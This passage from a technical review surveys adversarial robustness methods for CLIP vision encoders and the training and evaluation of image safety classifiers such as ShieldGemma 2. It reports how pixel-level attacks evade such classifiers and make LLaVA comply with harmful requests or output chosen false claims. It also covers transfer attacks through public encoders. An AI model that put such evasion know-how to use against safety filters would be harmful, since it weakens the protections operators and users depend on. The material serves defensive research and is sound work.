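Training minimizes the squared distance between the new encoder's features for the worst changed image $z$ and the original encoder's features for the clean image $x$. The allowed changes include no change ($z=x$), so this loss is never smaller than $\lVert\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\rVert_2^2$. A low loss therefore guarantees that the two encoders produce nearly the same features for $x$. The connector and language model then receive almost the same input as before, so a developer can put the new encoder into a finished VLM without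 retraining the rest.

A similar guarantee covers CLIP's comparisons with text. For any text $t$, Schlarmann and colleagues proved that

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\frac{2\,\lVert\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\rVert_2}.$$

If the original vector has length 10 and the new one is 0.5 away, no similarity score can change by more than 0.1. In practice the loss never reaches zero, so some drift remains.

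They trained encoders with both methods on ImageNet, using ten inner steps and budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The table gives their average accuracy in percent over 13 object and scene datasets that the encoders had not trained on. It also gives LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, after they replaced its encoder.

| Encoder (training budget) | Recognition, clean | At 2/255 | At 4/255 | LLaVA, clean | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
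|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE (2/255) | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE (4/255) | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

FARE outperforms TeCoA mainly on clean images. Under attack the two are close, and TeCoA is sometimes ahead. Both show a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy that recurs throughout this research. Raising the maximum perturbation in FARE's training from 2/255 to 4/255 increased recognition accuracy by 12 points under the stronger attack but reduced it by 6 points on clean images.

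Averages like these can mislead. One of the 13 datasets, PCAM, tests whether a model can tell if a tissue image contains a tumour. FARE's 4/255 encoder scored 50.0 percent on it without an attack and 50.2 percent with one. A model that gives nearly every image the same answer, whether or not the image is attacked, would get the same score. Without PCAM, FARE's small lead over TeCoA at 4/255 disappears. A safety classifier also chooses between two answers, so it could appear robust for the same reason.

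The drop in accuracy on clean images also varies by task. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 37.1 percent to 31.9 percent with a FARE encoder trained at 2/255, and to 27.6 percent with one trained at 4/255. This drop could matter more for a safety classifier than the average across tasks, since the offensive part of a hateful meme is often its caption.

In another test, attackers tried to make LLaVA output a sentence of their choice, such as a false claim about vaccines. At 4/255, they succeeded on all 150 attempts with the original encoder, on 3 with FARE trained at 2/255 and on none with FARE trained at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 search steps per image. They found that attacks with 500 steps succeeded much less often, so a shorter search would have made the original model look safer than it was.

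They also showed that images altered to fool OpenFlamingo, another VLM with the same encoder, made LLaVA's captions much worse. After the researchers gave LLaVA a robust encoder, those images had little effect. An operator who keeps a classifier's weights secret may therefore still be vulnerable if the classifier uses a public encoder.

The training takes fairly little compute, about 0.2 percent of what training CLIP takes, according to Schlarmann and colleagues. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) used a smaller version of CLIP and measured 91 minutes for one pass over ImageNet with FARE and 24 minutes with TeCoA. That difference is close to what one would expect if FARE takes ten inner steps and TeCoA its original two. FARE finished sooner overall, in about three hours on two graphics cards, because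 it needed only two passes and TeCoA needed ten.

### Sim-CLIP and the difficulty of comparing results

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replaced FARE's squared distance with cosine similarity. Their program feeds a clean image and its altered copy through the same encoder, which gives vectors $R_c$ and $R_p$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sim-CLIP}}=-\tfrac12\Big[\cos\big(R_p,\mathrm{sg}(R_c)\big)+\cos\big(R_c,\mathrm{sg}(R_p)\big)\Big].$$

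The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) marks a vector that the program treats as a constant in that part of the calculation. Without it, the encoder could reach a perfect score by giving every image the same vector.

Hossain and Imteaj argue that the squared distance in FARE's loss favours similar pixels over similar meaning. This criticism is doubtful because FARE measures distance between feature vectors, not pixels. A weakness of their own loss is that it contains no frozen copy of CLIP, so nothing in it ties the new features to the old ones. The new encoder probably stays compatible with LLaVA because training is short and starts from CLIP's weights.

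They scored LLaVA's captions with CIDEr, which measures how well a caption matches human-written ones and can exceed 100. With encoders trained at 4/255, the results on the COCO photographs were:

| Encoder | Clean | At 2/255 | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.9 | 21.8 | 13.5 | 2.4 |
| TeCoA | 110.3 | 95.5 | 75.6 | 35.3 |
| FARE | 119.4 | 100.5 | 83.5 | 41.6 |
| Sim-CLIP | 122.3 | 108.1 | 90.3 | 44.3 |

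Sim-CLIP leads throughout, but the attack may have been weak. For FARE trained at 2/255 and attacked at 2/255, Hossain and Imteaj report a caption score of 105.2. Schlarmann and colleagues had reported 53.6 for the same combination, and Cui and colleagues, who modelled their attack procedure on Schlarmann's, later got 70.1. The original CLIP, which has no defence, scored 21.8 in the Sim-CLIP paper and 4.0 in the FARE paper. The ranking within each paper may hold, but scores from different papers can't be compared.

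Every encoder in the table lost more than 60 percent of its clean score at a noise level of 8/255. Most robust encoders are trained at 2/255 or 4/255, so an attacker needs only slightly more noise to exceed the training range.

### Newer methods, 2024 to 2026

Most later methods use text as TeCoA does, but also keep the model close to the original CLIP. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) introduced PMG-AFT, which also penalises the new model when its class predictions differ from the original's. Its accuracy under attack averaged 5 points higher than TeCoA's. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* introduced QT-AFT, which uses detailed captions instead of class names. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) replaced labelled classification data with image-text pairs from the web, making fine-tuning more like CLIP's original training.

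Captions are also the basis of DAFT, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, published in July 2026. It adds a second term to FARE's loss. This term pulls the features of an altered image towards the image's own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption in the batch. Wang and colleagues trained every method on COCO at 4/255 and tested recognition on 11 other datasets:

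| Encoder | Clean | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 40.4 | 26.9 | 16.5 |
| FARE | 58.3 | 37.7 | 21.6 |
| DAFT | 57.4 | 38.9 | 23.0 |

DAFT gained a little over one point under attack and lost about one on clean images. The pattern was similar in LLaVA. With the DAFT encoder, LLaVA's average accuracy on four question-answering datasets was 47.5 percent without an attack and 30.1 percent under attack at 2/255. The corresponding scores were 48.1 and 29.0 percent with the FARE encoder, and 55.3 and 2.5 percent with LLaVA's original encoder.

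When Wang and colleagues replaced the captions with COCO's category labels, DAFT's recognition accuracy under attack fell from 38.9 to 26.5 percent, well below that of FARE, which uses no labels. "Safe" and "unsafe" are even coarser labels than COCO's categories, which is a reason for caution about training a robust encoder directly on safety labels.

In October 2026, Cui and colleagues published a method called TRAG, and their analysis explains how several of these approaches relate. Let $\Delta r$ be the difference between the new encoder's features for an altered image and the original encoder's features for the clean one, with both vectors scaled to length 1. The penalty then has the form

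$$\Delta r^{\top} M\,\Delta r,$$

where the matrix $M$ decides which directions of change cost most. If $M$ is the identity matrix, every direction costs the same, as in FARE. Methods that match class predictions penalise mainly the directions that separate one candidate class name from another. TRAG measures how the text encoder's output moves when the wording's numerical representation changes slightly, and penalises movement in those directions. The aim is to protect meanings near the known class names as well as the names themselves.

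Cui and colleagues compared the methods using a budget of 2/255 in both training and testing. The recognition figures are averages over 16 datasets, and the LLaVA figures are again for VQAv2, under the more damaging of two attacks. All the figures are for CLIP encoders of the size LLaVA uses.

| Method | Recognition, clean | Recognition, attacked | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
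| TeCoA | 64.1 | 40.0 | 65.6 | 39.8 |
| FARE | 69.1 | 45.0 | 67.9 | 48.1 |
| QT-AFT | 69.1 | 45.4 | 68.4 | 48.0 |
| AGFT | 67.4 | 46.8 | 63.9 | 36.6 |
| TRAG | 70.8 | 49.5 | 69.3 | 48.7 |

TRAG scores highest in every column, but in LLaVA its lead over the two-year-old FARE under attack is only 0.6 points. Much of its lead in recognition comes from using class labels and feature matching together. When Cui and colleagues used an equal-weight penalty in their own training set-up, a smaller encoder scored 34.4 percent under attack, compared with 29.3 percent for FARE. Using TRAG's matrix raised the score to 35.1 percent.

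*AGFT* (2026) describes a method that scored better than FARE on recognition under attack but did much worse in LLaVA, with or without an attack. AGFT matches the original model's predictions but lets the underlying features move, and Cui and colleagues measured about three times as much feature movement for it as for FARE. This fits the earlier warning about TeCoA that a VLM depends on the features themselves. A developer choosing an encoder for a safety classifier should therefore test it inside a VLM rather than rely on recognition scores.

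The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness has eased but remains. With the smaller encoder, TRAG's clean accuracy fell from 63.7 percent at a noise budget of 1/255 to 54.6 percent at 4/255. The original CLIP scored 65.6 percent. TRAG's accuracy under attack fell from 44.4 to 22.2 percent over the same range, as the attacks grew stronger with the budget.

Using a robust encoder alongside the original CLIP doesn't avoid the trade-off between robustness and performance on clean images. Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA one of their web-scale robust encoders, and on one benchmark it scored 68 on clean images and 60 under worst-case noise of 2/255. With the original CLIP, it scored 76 and 35. With both encoders, it scored the same as with CLIP alone.

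### Robust encoders in safety classifiers

Recognizing objects and answering questions about photos are very different from applying a safety policy. A picture of a knife on a chopping board and one of a knife at someone's throat contain the same object. Under attack, an encoder could still identify the knife but lose the information that makes the second picture unsafe.

The closest direct test comes from Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They built a simple detector of pornographic images that finds the most similar picture in a labelled collection and copies its label. They tested it with the original CLIP and with a version trained by FARE at 4/255, and compared both with an existing detector that LAION had used to clean its web dataset. The attacks changed colour values by up to 8/255.

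| Detector | Safe images flagged (FPR) | Unsafe images caught | Unsafe images caught under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 4.6 | 99.4 | 4.2 |
| CLIP trained with FARE | 7.8 | 98.4 | 82.8 |
| LAION's detector | 1.8 | 99.6 | 28.2 |
| LAION's detector with FARE-trained CLIP | 10.4 | 99.8 | 91.0 |

The attack success rate fell from 96 to 17 percent, even though the attacks were twice as large as those used in training. This is good evidence that a robust encoder can help with at least one kind of safety decision. The FARE-trained detector also raised more false alarms. On a platform where 1 image in 100 is unsafe, it would flag about 770 harmless images in every 10,000, compared with about 455 for the original CLIP.

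The attackers knew the encoder but not the labelled collection or the classifier LAION had added on top. With full access to LAION's detector, attackers got every unsafe image past it, so the FARE-trained detector would probably do worse than 83 percent against a better-informed attacker.

FARE also did better than TeCoA here. In a version of the test with a third category for suggestive pictures, the FARE-trained encoder correctly labelled 92 percent of unsafe images without an attack, and the TeCoA-trained one 79 percent. Yet TeCoA had done better when Croce and colleagues tested how well encoders predict which of two pictures people find more similar to a third. TeCoA's training on ImageNet's classes probably did more damage to features for sexual content, which those classes barely cover.

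This detector reads no policy and covers only one category. There seems to be no published test of a FARE-style encoder inside a VLM that judges images against a written policy. Such a test would be fairly easy to run on PerspectiveVision or the first LlavaGuard, both LLaVA models. If fine-tuning left the encoder unchanged, a developer could replace it and measure the ASR and FPR again. The decision threshold might need adjusting, since even small shifts in the features can move the scores. Malik, Naseer and Khan found that direct adversarial training of a VLM failed until they replaced its encoder, which suggests that the robust encoder should be in place before fine-tuning.

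Even a successful test would cover only changes within a set budget. Making a picture 10 percent brighter is a modest edit, but it moves a colour value of 150 by 15 levels, well over the 8 levels that a budget of 8/255 allows. Some protection remains beyond the limit. Schlarmann and colleagues tested images designed to make LLaVA answer harmful requests, with changes of up to 64 levels. With the original CLIP, LLaVA complied with 36 of 40 requests, up from 12 when the images were unaltered. With FARE, it complied with 23, up from 13. They regard this result as preliminary because stronger attacks of that kind may exist.

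Robust training may even worsen performance on difficult images that nobody has optimised against the model. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested VLMs on naturally difficult images in classification, segmentation and question answering, and the robust version of CLIP did worse than the original in most cases. Malik and colleagues got better results on ordinary corruptions, but their encoders had far more adversarial training, which may explain part of the difference.

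FARE trains the new encoder to reproduce the original CLIP's features for each clean image, so it doesn't help with hidden words or other disguises that the original misses. If the original doesn't detect a word formed by the shading of a landscape, a perfectly trained FARE encoder won't either. To change that, developers have to tune the encoder on images that contain hidden words, labeled with those words.

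## ShieldGemma 2: synthetic and borderline training images, April 2025

Training a classifier on harder images can also make it more reliable. Google did this with ShieldGemma 2, its four-billion-parameter classifier built on Gemma 3, using borderline scenes without pixel noise or hidden words. *Safer and Multimodal* (Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins, 2025) announced the model on 12 March 2025 and recommended it for screening either images that users send to a VLM or the output of an image generator. The technical paper followed in April.

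*ShieldGemma 2* argues that earlier classifiers such as LlavaGuard and PerspectiveVision depended on general-purpose image collections, which may contain few pictures near the boundary of any particular policy. Its developers wanted a way to generate such pictures automatically for any chosen policy.

### From a policy to 10,000 images

ShieldGemma 2 has three default policies. The first prohibits images of explicit or graphic sexual acts. The second, on dangerous content, prohibits images that facilitate or encourage harmful activities, such as building explosives or promoting terrorism. The third prohibits images of shocking or gratuitous violence, including extreme injuries and cruelty to animals. Operators can also write their own policies, but Google fine-tuned the model only on these three.

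To generate images for a policy, the developers first write a problem definition, which contains the policy, its exceptions, the required format and a few worked examples. A program then expands this definition into several trees. One divides broad topics into narrower ones, and others cover the people targeted, the context, the region and the style of picture, such as pixel art or vintage photography.

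The program writes an image prompt by combining one leaf from each tree. In the paper's example, the leaves are arms and ammunition (under terrorism), social media, Africa and pointillism. The resulting prompt describes a pointillist painting of a man firing a rifle into a crowded market in Marrakech.

Crossing even modest trees of 20 topics, 10 contexts, 15 regions and 12 styles would give 36,000 combinations, and one more style would add 3,000. It also keeps harmful content from being tied to one visual style. If every violent training image were a photograph and every painting were harmless, a classifier could learn to treat paintings as safe. Qu and colleagues had found that existing classifiers often missed unsafe images in a painterly style.

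But the trees contain only what their designers thought to include, so a type of harm missing from every branch will not appear in the images, however many combinations the program draws.

Google's Imagen models turned the prompts into about 10,000 images per policy, in various shapes and resolutions. The developers repeated the process several times. After assessing the results, they adjusted the model's settings, refined the trees or added worked examples.

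A prompt does not determine the label of the image it produces, because the generator may leave out the harmful part or the policy may not clearly apply. The label for the market scene is debatable. The scene plainly shows terrorism, but the dangerous content policy prohibits *encouraging* terrorism, which a painting of an attack doesn't necessarily do.

### Web images chosen by their captions

The rest of the training images came from WebLI, a Google collection of about 10 billion captioned web images. The developers ran a text safety classifier on the captions of a large random sample. They kept the images whose captions the classifier gave a probability above 0.1 of violating at least one policy, then drew 120,000 of those at random. This gave about four web images for every synthetic one, not counting the borderline images described below.

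The low cut-off of 0.1 lets through many captions that are probably harmless but mention something related to a policy, such as a hunting rifle or a surgical operation. Their images can serve as harmless lookalikes. The method also takes little compute, because a text classifier can process captions much faster than a VLM can process images.

It finds only harm that the caption hints at, so a gory photograph captioned "my weekend" would probably fall below the cut-off.

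### Labels from Gemini

Google used a larger model, Gemini 2 Flash, to label the training data. The prompt contained the detailed policy and a few examples with answers. The prompt also used Tree of Thoughts, which breaks a question into smaller ones and works through them as branches of a decision tree. Under the violence policy, the model might first decide whether an image shows an injury, then whether the injury is extreme, and finally whether the violence is gratuitous.

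This made extensive human annotation unnecessary. A developer who changes a policy can rewrite the prompt and relabel the whole collection without training new annotators. LlavaGuard's training, by contrast, depended on human ratings.

The smaller model also learns Gemini's mistakes. If Gemini regularly treats medical photographs as gore, ShieldGemma 2 will learn to do the same, and a test with labels from Gemini would count those errors as correct.

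In a passage about evaluation, Google's *ShieldGemma model card* says that image safety labels were "also human-labelled" and that the developers checked for cases that "eluded the model". It doesn't specify how many labels people checked or whether the cases they found went back into training.

### Training and scoring

The developers randomly split the training data in half. The correct output was "Yes" or "No" for one half, and a short structured text containing the verdict and a reason for the other. A separate language model had condensed these reasons from Gemini's longer reasoning.

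The reasons were meant to improve the model's understanding of why an image breaks a policy. They also make the verdict a smaller part of the training loss, which counts every token of an answer. In a 40-token answer, the verdict is only one term of 40. Half the examples contain only a verdict, so the model still gets plenty of direct training on the decision it will have to make. The paper includes no comparison with a model trained only on verdicts, so nobody outside Google can tell how much the reasons helped.

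Training ran for 4,000 steps with 64 examples in each, or 256,000 examples in total.

In use, the operator needs only the score and not a written reason. Since $e^{LL/T}$ equals $p^{1/T}$ for a token with probability $p$, the score formula given earlier can also be written as

$$\text{score}=\frac{p_Y^{1/T}+\alpha}{p_Y^{1/T}+p_N^{1/T}+2\alpha},$$

where $p_Y$ and $p_N$ are the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This form makes it easier to see why the formula needs $\alpha$ as well as $T$.

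Suppose the model assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2 for one image. For a second image, it assigns them 0.03 and 0.01, with the remaining 0.96 on tokens that don't answer the question. With $T=1$ and $\alpha=0$, both images score 0.75, because only the ratio of "Yes" to "No" matters. With $\alpha=0.1$, the first scores 0.7/1.0, or 0.70, and the second 0.13/0.24, or 0.54. The second score falls more because "Yes" and "No" have little probability between them. With $T=2$ and $\alpha=0$, both images score 0.63.

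The score exceeds 0.5 exactly when "Yes" is more probable than "No", so neither setting can move a score across 0.5. The settings matter only to operators who use a different threshold.

Each request covers one policy, so checking an image against all three takes three requests. The image and the opening of the prompt are the same each time, so the developers recommend storing the model's intermediate results for that shared part to save computation.

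### Borderline Adversarial Data Generation

ShieldGemma 2 is an example of adversarial retraining because of one step, Borderline Adversarial Data Generation (BADG). BADG relies on ShieldGemma 1, a text-only classifier that Google released in 2024.

The developers generated image prompts that ShieldGemma 1 misjudged. To decide what counted as a mistake, they compared its verdict with that of a much larger judge based on Gemini. If $s(p)$ is ShieldGemma 1's verdict on a prompt $p$ and $g(p)$ is the judge's, the useful prompts are those with

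$$s(p)\neq g(p).$$

The ShieldGemma 2 team wanted both harmful prompts that ShieldGemma 1 passed and harmless ones that it flagged. They then made images from these prompts and added them to the training data. The paper covers this in one short paragraph and doesn't give the number of images or the proportion of each kind of mistake.

ShieldGemma 1, an earlier text model, is thus a stand-in for the classifier that Google wanted to improve. It misclassified the prompts, but the paper doesn't show that ShieldGemma 2 would have misclassified the resulting images. For BADG to find ShieldGemma 2's weak points, the judge has to be right about the prompt, the image made from it also has to be hard to classify, and the two classifiers have to share the weakness.

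The middle condition is the most doubtful. A text classifier might flag "a photographer shooting a model in an alley" because of the word "shooting", but the picture would show a man with a camera, which any VLM should recognise as harmless. Other prompts stay difficult as pictures. With an actor covered in stage blood, the viewer still has to decide whether the injury is real and whether that matters under the policy.

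The two classifiers may share weaknesses, since both come from Google's Gemma family and answer the same kind of question about similar policies. If ShieldGemma 1 misjudges where news reporting ends and gratuitous violence begins, ShieldGemma 2 might well do the same. The developers could have tested this by training a version of ShieldGemma 2 without BADG and counting its errors on the new images, but they report no such count.

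The ShieldGemma 2 paper also doesn't describe a second round of collecting the model's own mistakes and training on them. That would have been closer to the usual retraining loop, and it would have caught purely visual errors, such as mistaking a red scarf for a wound, which a search through text prompts is unlikely to find.

### What BADG changed

To measure the effect of BADG, the developers trained a second version of the model without the BADG images. They tested both versions on an internal benchmark with about 500 synthetic images for each policy. The table gives the results in percent.

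| Policy | Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Without BADG | 85.9 | 91.4 | 88.6 |
| Sexual | With BADG | 87.6 | 89.7 | 88.6 |
| Danger | Without BADG | 91.8 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| Danger | With BADG | 95.6 | 91.9 | 93.7 |
| Violence | Without BADG | 76.1 | 89.6 | 82.3 |
| Violence | With BADG | 80.3 | 90.4 | 85.0 |

BADG raised F1 by 2.4 points for danger and 2.7 points for violence, and did not change it for sexual content. The paper gives the loss from leaving BADG out as 2.6 percent for danger and 2.7 percent for violence, but the danger figure is relative (2.4 is 2.6 percent of 93.7) and the violence figure is a difference in points. The relative loss for violence is 3.2 percent.

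Nearly all of the improvement is in precision, which rose by 1.7 points for sexual content, 3.8 for danger and 4.2 for violence. Recall rose by 1.0 point for danger and 0.8 for violence, but fell by 1.7 for sexual content.

It helps to turn these percentages into images. According to *ShieldGemma 2*, 39 percent of the test images for the sexual policy were unsafe, 67 percent for danger and 32 percent for violence. With exactly 500 images per policy, the published figures imply roughly the following errors:

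| Policy | Unsafe images missed, without BADG | With BADG | Harmless images flagged, without BADG | With BADG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 17 of 195 | 20 of 195 | 29 of 305 | 25 of 305 |
| Danger | 30 of 335 | 27 of 335 | 27 of 165 | 14 of 165 |
| Violence | 17 of 160 | 15 of 160 | 45 of 340 | 35 of 340 |

Across the three policies, false alarms fell by about a quarter, from 101 to 74. Missed unsafe images fell by only one or two, from about 64 of 690. Despite the word "adversarial", BADG mainly taught the classifier to stop flagging harmless pictures. This is useful to an operator, but it doesn't show that the classifier became harder to evade.

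One possible explanation is that BADG produced more harmless lookalikes than unsafe images. Another is the choice of threshold. The developers applied "optimal thresholds" to ShieldGemma 2, and Kurniawan and colleagues describe the results as based on the best F1 score. If each version had its own threshold, some of the change in precision and recall may come from the difference in thresholds. This seems to have happened with the sexual policy, where precision rose by 1.7 points, recall fell by 1.7 and F1 did not change.

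The small changes in recall could easily be chance. The standard error of a recall $r$ measured on $n$ unsafe images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}},$$

which for a recall of 90 percent is about 1.6 points on 335 images and 2.4 points on 160. Every change in recall is about the size of one standard error or smaller. The drop in false alarms for danger, from 27 to 14, is harder to put down to luck. Both versions presumably judged the same images, so a comparison image by image would give a clearer answer, but the paper contains only totals.

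The developers don't mention replacing the BADG images they removed in the ablation with the same number of ordinary ones. Part of the gain may therefore come from having more training data, rather than from the difficulty of the images.

### ShieldGemma 2 against other models

The table compares results on the same benchmark for ShieldGemma 2, the untuned Gemma 3 model and classifiers from other developers. Each cell gives precision, recall and F1. All the models received Google's policies.

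| Policy | ShieldGemma 2 | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-4o mini | LlavaGuard 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 87.6 / 89.7 / 88.6 | 77.7 / 87.9 / 82.5 | 68.3 / 97.7 / 80.3 | 67.2 / 98.9 / 80.0 |
| Danger | 95.6 / 91.9 / 93.7 | 75.9 / 94.5 / 84.2 | 84.4 / 99.0 / 91.0 | 82.3 / 89.6 / 85.8 |
| Violence | 80.3 / 90.4 / 85.0 | 78.2 / 82.2 / 80.1 | 40.2 / 100.0 / 57.3 | 39.8 / 100.0 / 57.0 |

Overall, fine-tuning raised F1 over Gemma 3 by 6.1 points for sexual content, 9.5 for danger and 4.9 for violence. Taken at face value, the BADG gains account for about a quarter of the improvement on danger and just over half of that on violence. The ordinary synthetic and web images, with Gemini's labels, account for the rest.

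ShieldGemma 2 has the highest F1 on every policy but not the highest recall on any. On the danger policy, it missed about 27 of 335 unsafe images, while the untuned Gemma 3 missed about 18 and GPT-4o mini, a small general model from OpenAI, missed about 3. But GPT-4o mini also flagged about 61 of the 165 harmless images. Someone mainly worried about evasion might still prefer GPT-4o mini, at least for that policy.

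The comparison slightly favours Google's two models, ShieldGemma 2 and Gemma 3, because the developers chose thresholds for them, while GPT-4o mini and LlavaGuard had no adjustable threshold in this test. On violence, GPT-4o mini and LlavaGuard caught every unsafe image but also flagged most of the harmless ones, which is the kind of imbalance a higher threshold can correct. The benefit to ShieldGemma 2 was small, since its F1 was 0.8 percent lower with a plain "Yes" or "No".

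The paper also reports an average PR-AUC of 89.1 percent for ShieldGemma 2, but this figure is almost certainly a mislabeled average F1 score. It is exactly the mean of the three F1 scores in the table, and the reported leads over the other models (6.8, 12.9 and 14.8 points) also match the differences in mean F1. PR-AUC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold, would have been a fairer basis for comparison because it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

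Google's results for LlavaGuard are also inconsistent. With LlavaGuard's original policy, the paper reports 67 percent precision and 100 percent recall for the danger category, which is what a classifier would get by flagging every image. Google's model card lists 47 percent recall for what appears to be the same test.

A larger problem is that Google made the test images with the same pipeline as the training images, using the same kind of trees, prompts and generator. ShieldGemma 2 had therefore trained on thousands of very similar images, and the other models had not. The test labels went through a validation step, but Gemini was central to producing the training labels, and a classifier that labels images as Gemini does has an advantage if the test labels also match Gemini's.

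### UnsafeBench with Google's labels

To test on outside images, the developers used UnsafeBench. They kept the test images whose categories were closest to their own policies and relabelled them under those policies, which left 603 real and generated images. Google's definitions are much narrower than the original ones, so many images changed from unsafe to safe. For instance, some pictures that Qu and colleagues had classified as sexual content were not explicit enough to violate Google's policy.

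On the sexual policy, ShieldGemma 2 had an F1 of 64.2 percent, compared with 57.1 for GPT-4o mini, 50.4 for Gemma 3 and 42.1 for LlavaGuard. It kept its lead, but its score was 24 points lower than on the internal benchmark. Some of that drop is expected if relabelling made unsafe images rarer. The other models' scores also fell, by 23 to 38 points.

The danger and violence categories had too few unsafe images left for a meaningful F1 score, so the developers reported each model's false positive rate on the harmless images. The next table compares those rates with the false positive rates on the internal benchmark, which are calculated from that benchmark's precision, recall and share of unsafe images. All figures are rounded percentages.

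| Policy and test set | ShieldGemma 2 | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger, internal | 9 | 61 | 37 |
| Danger, UnsafeBench | 11 | 6 | 8 |
| Violence, internal | 10 | 11 | 70 |
| Violence, UnsafeBench | 4 | 43 | 38 |

ShieldGemma 2's large advantage in the danger category of the internal benchmark disappeared on outside images, where both general models raised fewer false alarms. Threshold choice may explain part of this. Two thirds of the internal danger images were unsafe, so the threshold that gave Gemma 3 its best F1 probably flagged many images. But one would also expect this reversal if ShieldGemma 2 had learned the particular kinds of harmless lookalike that Google's pipeline produces.

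The violence results show the opposite pattern. ShieldGemma 2 and Gemma 3 performed about equally on the internal images, but on UnsafeBench ShieldGemma 2 flagged only a tenth as many harmless images as Gemma 3. This is the paper's best evidence that the training carries over to unfamiliar images.

FPR alone doesn't show how well a classifier works, because one that passes every image has an FPR of zero. In the danger category, ShieldGemma 2 caught all the unsafe images and the two general models caught 80 percent. The paper doesn't report how many images were tested, so 80 percent could mean as few as four out of five. It also gives no recall for violence. The developers didn't run the version without BADG on UnsafeBench, so the effect of BADG on images from outside Google's pipeline is unknown.

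### What Google did not test

The paper's title calls ShieldGemma 2 robust, but none of the paper's experiments involves an attack, so there is no attack success rate before or after BADG. The developers didn't add optimised pixel changes, blur or compression to the test images, and they didn't hold back any type of difficult image from training to test whether the classifier could handle it. The miss rates of 8 to 10 percent on the internal benchmark are for images that nobody had altered to evade the classifier.

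Google acknowledges several limits of ShieldGemma 2. The model is not designed for images whose harm comes from combining a picture with overlaid text when each may be harmless alone, as in many hateful memes. It judges single images and can't follow a conversation that mixes text and pictures. It accepts other policies, but Google didn't fine-tune it for them. Google's model card adds that the training covered only English and that the model is "highly sensitive" to how a user words the policy.

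Later tests by other developers are less favourable, though none is an entirely fair test of the model. *SingGuard* reports an F1 of 0.53 for ShieldGemma 2 on UnsafeBench and an average of 0.71 over six sets of images, about the same as Qwen3-VL-8B, a general VLM without safety training. UnsafeBench's original 11 categories cover far more than Google's three policies, which probably accounts for much of the difference from Google's own results. Ant Group also scored every model by looking for a written verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", whereas ShieldGemma 2 is designed to give a score for "Yes" and "No". SingGuard itself was trained on images from UnsafeBench's training portion.

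*Going PLACES* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much harmful material gets through. Participants in the Global South tried to make image generators produce harmful images. Of the images they identified as harmful, ShieldGemma 2 rated 55.5 percent safe, using its three default policies and a threshold of 0.5.

The participants were trying to get around the image generators, not the classifier, so this figure is not an attack success rate. Their idea of harm may also have been broader than Google's policies. The images they marked as sexually explicit passed most often, even though sexual content is one of the three areas that Google trained for. But Google's rule covers only explicit or graphic acts, so some of those images may have been merely suggestive, and the classifier may have been right to pass them. Either way, an operator who relied on the default policies would have let through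 more than half of what these participants considered harmful.

### Successors by late 2026

When ShieldGemma 2 launched, Kurniawan and colleagues hoped to offer it in smaller sizes and for more kinds of harm "in the near future". As of early December 2026, Google doesn't appear to have done either, or to have released a ShieldGemma 3. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's product page for ShieldGemma 2 listed only the original text classifiers and the four-billion-parameter image model.

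Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 (The Next Web, 2026), so ShieldGemma 2 now uses an outdated base model. That October, *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Dua and Schechter Vera, 2026) announced a new version of another Gemma offshoot, a small model that converts text and images into vectors.

Researchers still use ShieldGemma 2 for comparison. *FVH-Bench* (October 2026), a benchmark for image generators, gives it a custom policy covering ten areas of risk, including health misinformation and harmful disinformation. The policy goes well beyond the three subjects the classifier was trained on, so a poor result there would reveal little about Google's training images.

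ShieldGemma 2's closest newer counterpart is Shieldstral, an open three-billion-parameter classifier whose release the French company Mistral AI announced on 4 August 2026 in *Introducing Shieldstral*. Like ShieldGemma 2, it takes a written policy and calculates a score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It also accepts text. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, report that it averaged an F1 of 83.8 percent on three image benchmarks, including UnsafeBench. The next-best model reached 77.6 percent, and the models it beat included ShieldGemma 2 at a threshold of 0.5.

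Mistral's developers, by contrast, considered it impractical to alter images on a large scale, so they varied the question instead, using a language model to write about 2,000 phrasings. To make a hard example, they paired an image with a question about a neighbouring category, such as one kind of violence when the image shows another. This takes far fewer resources than generating new images, and it trains the model to apply the policy precisely. But the images are no harder to interpret, so the classifier gets no practice with ones that are visually ambiguous or altered to evade it.

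## A million synthetic pairs with perturbed images added, April 2025

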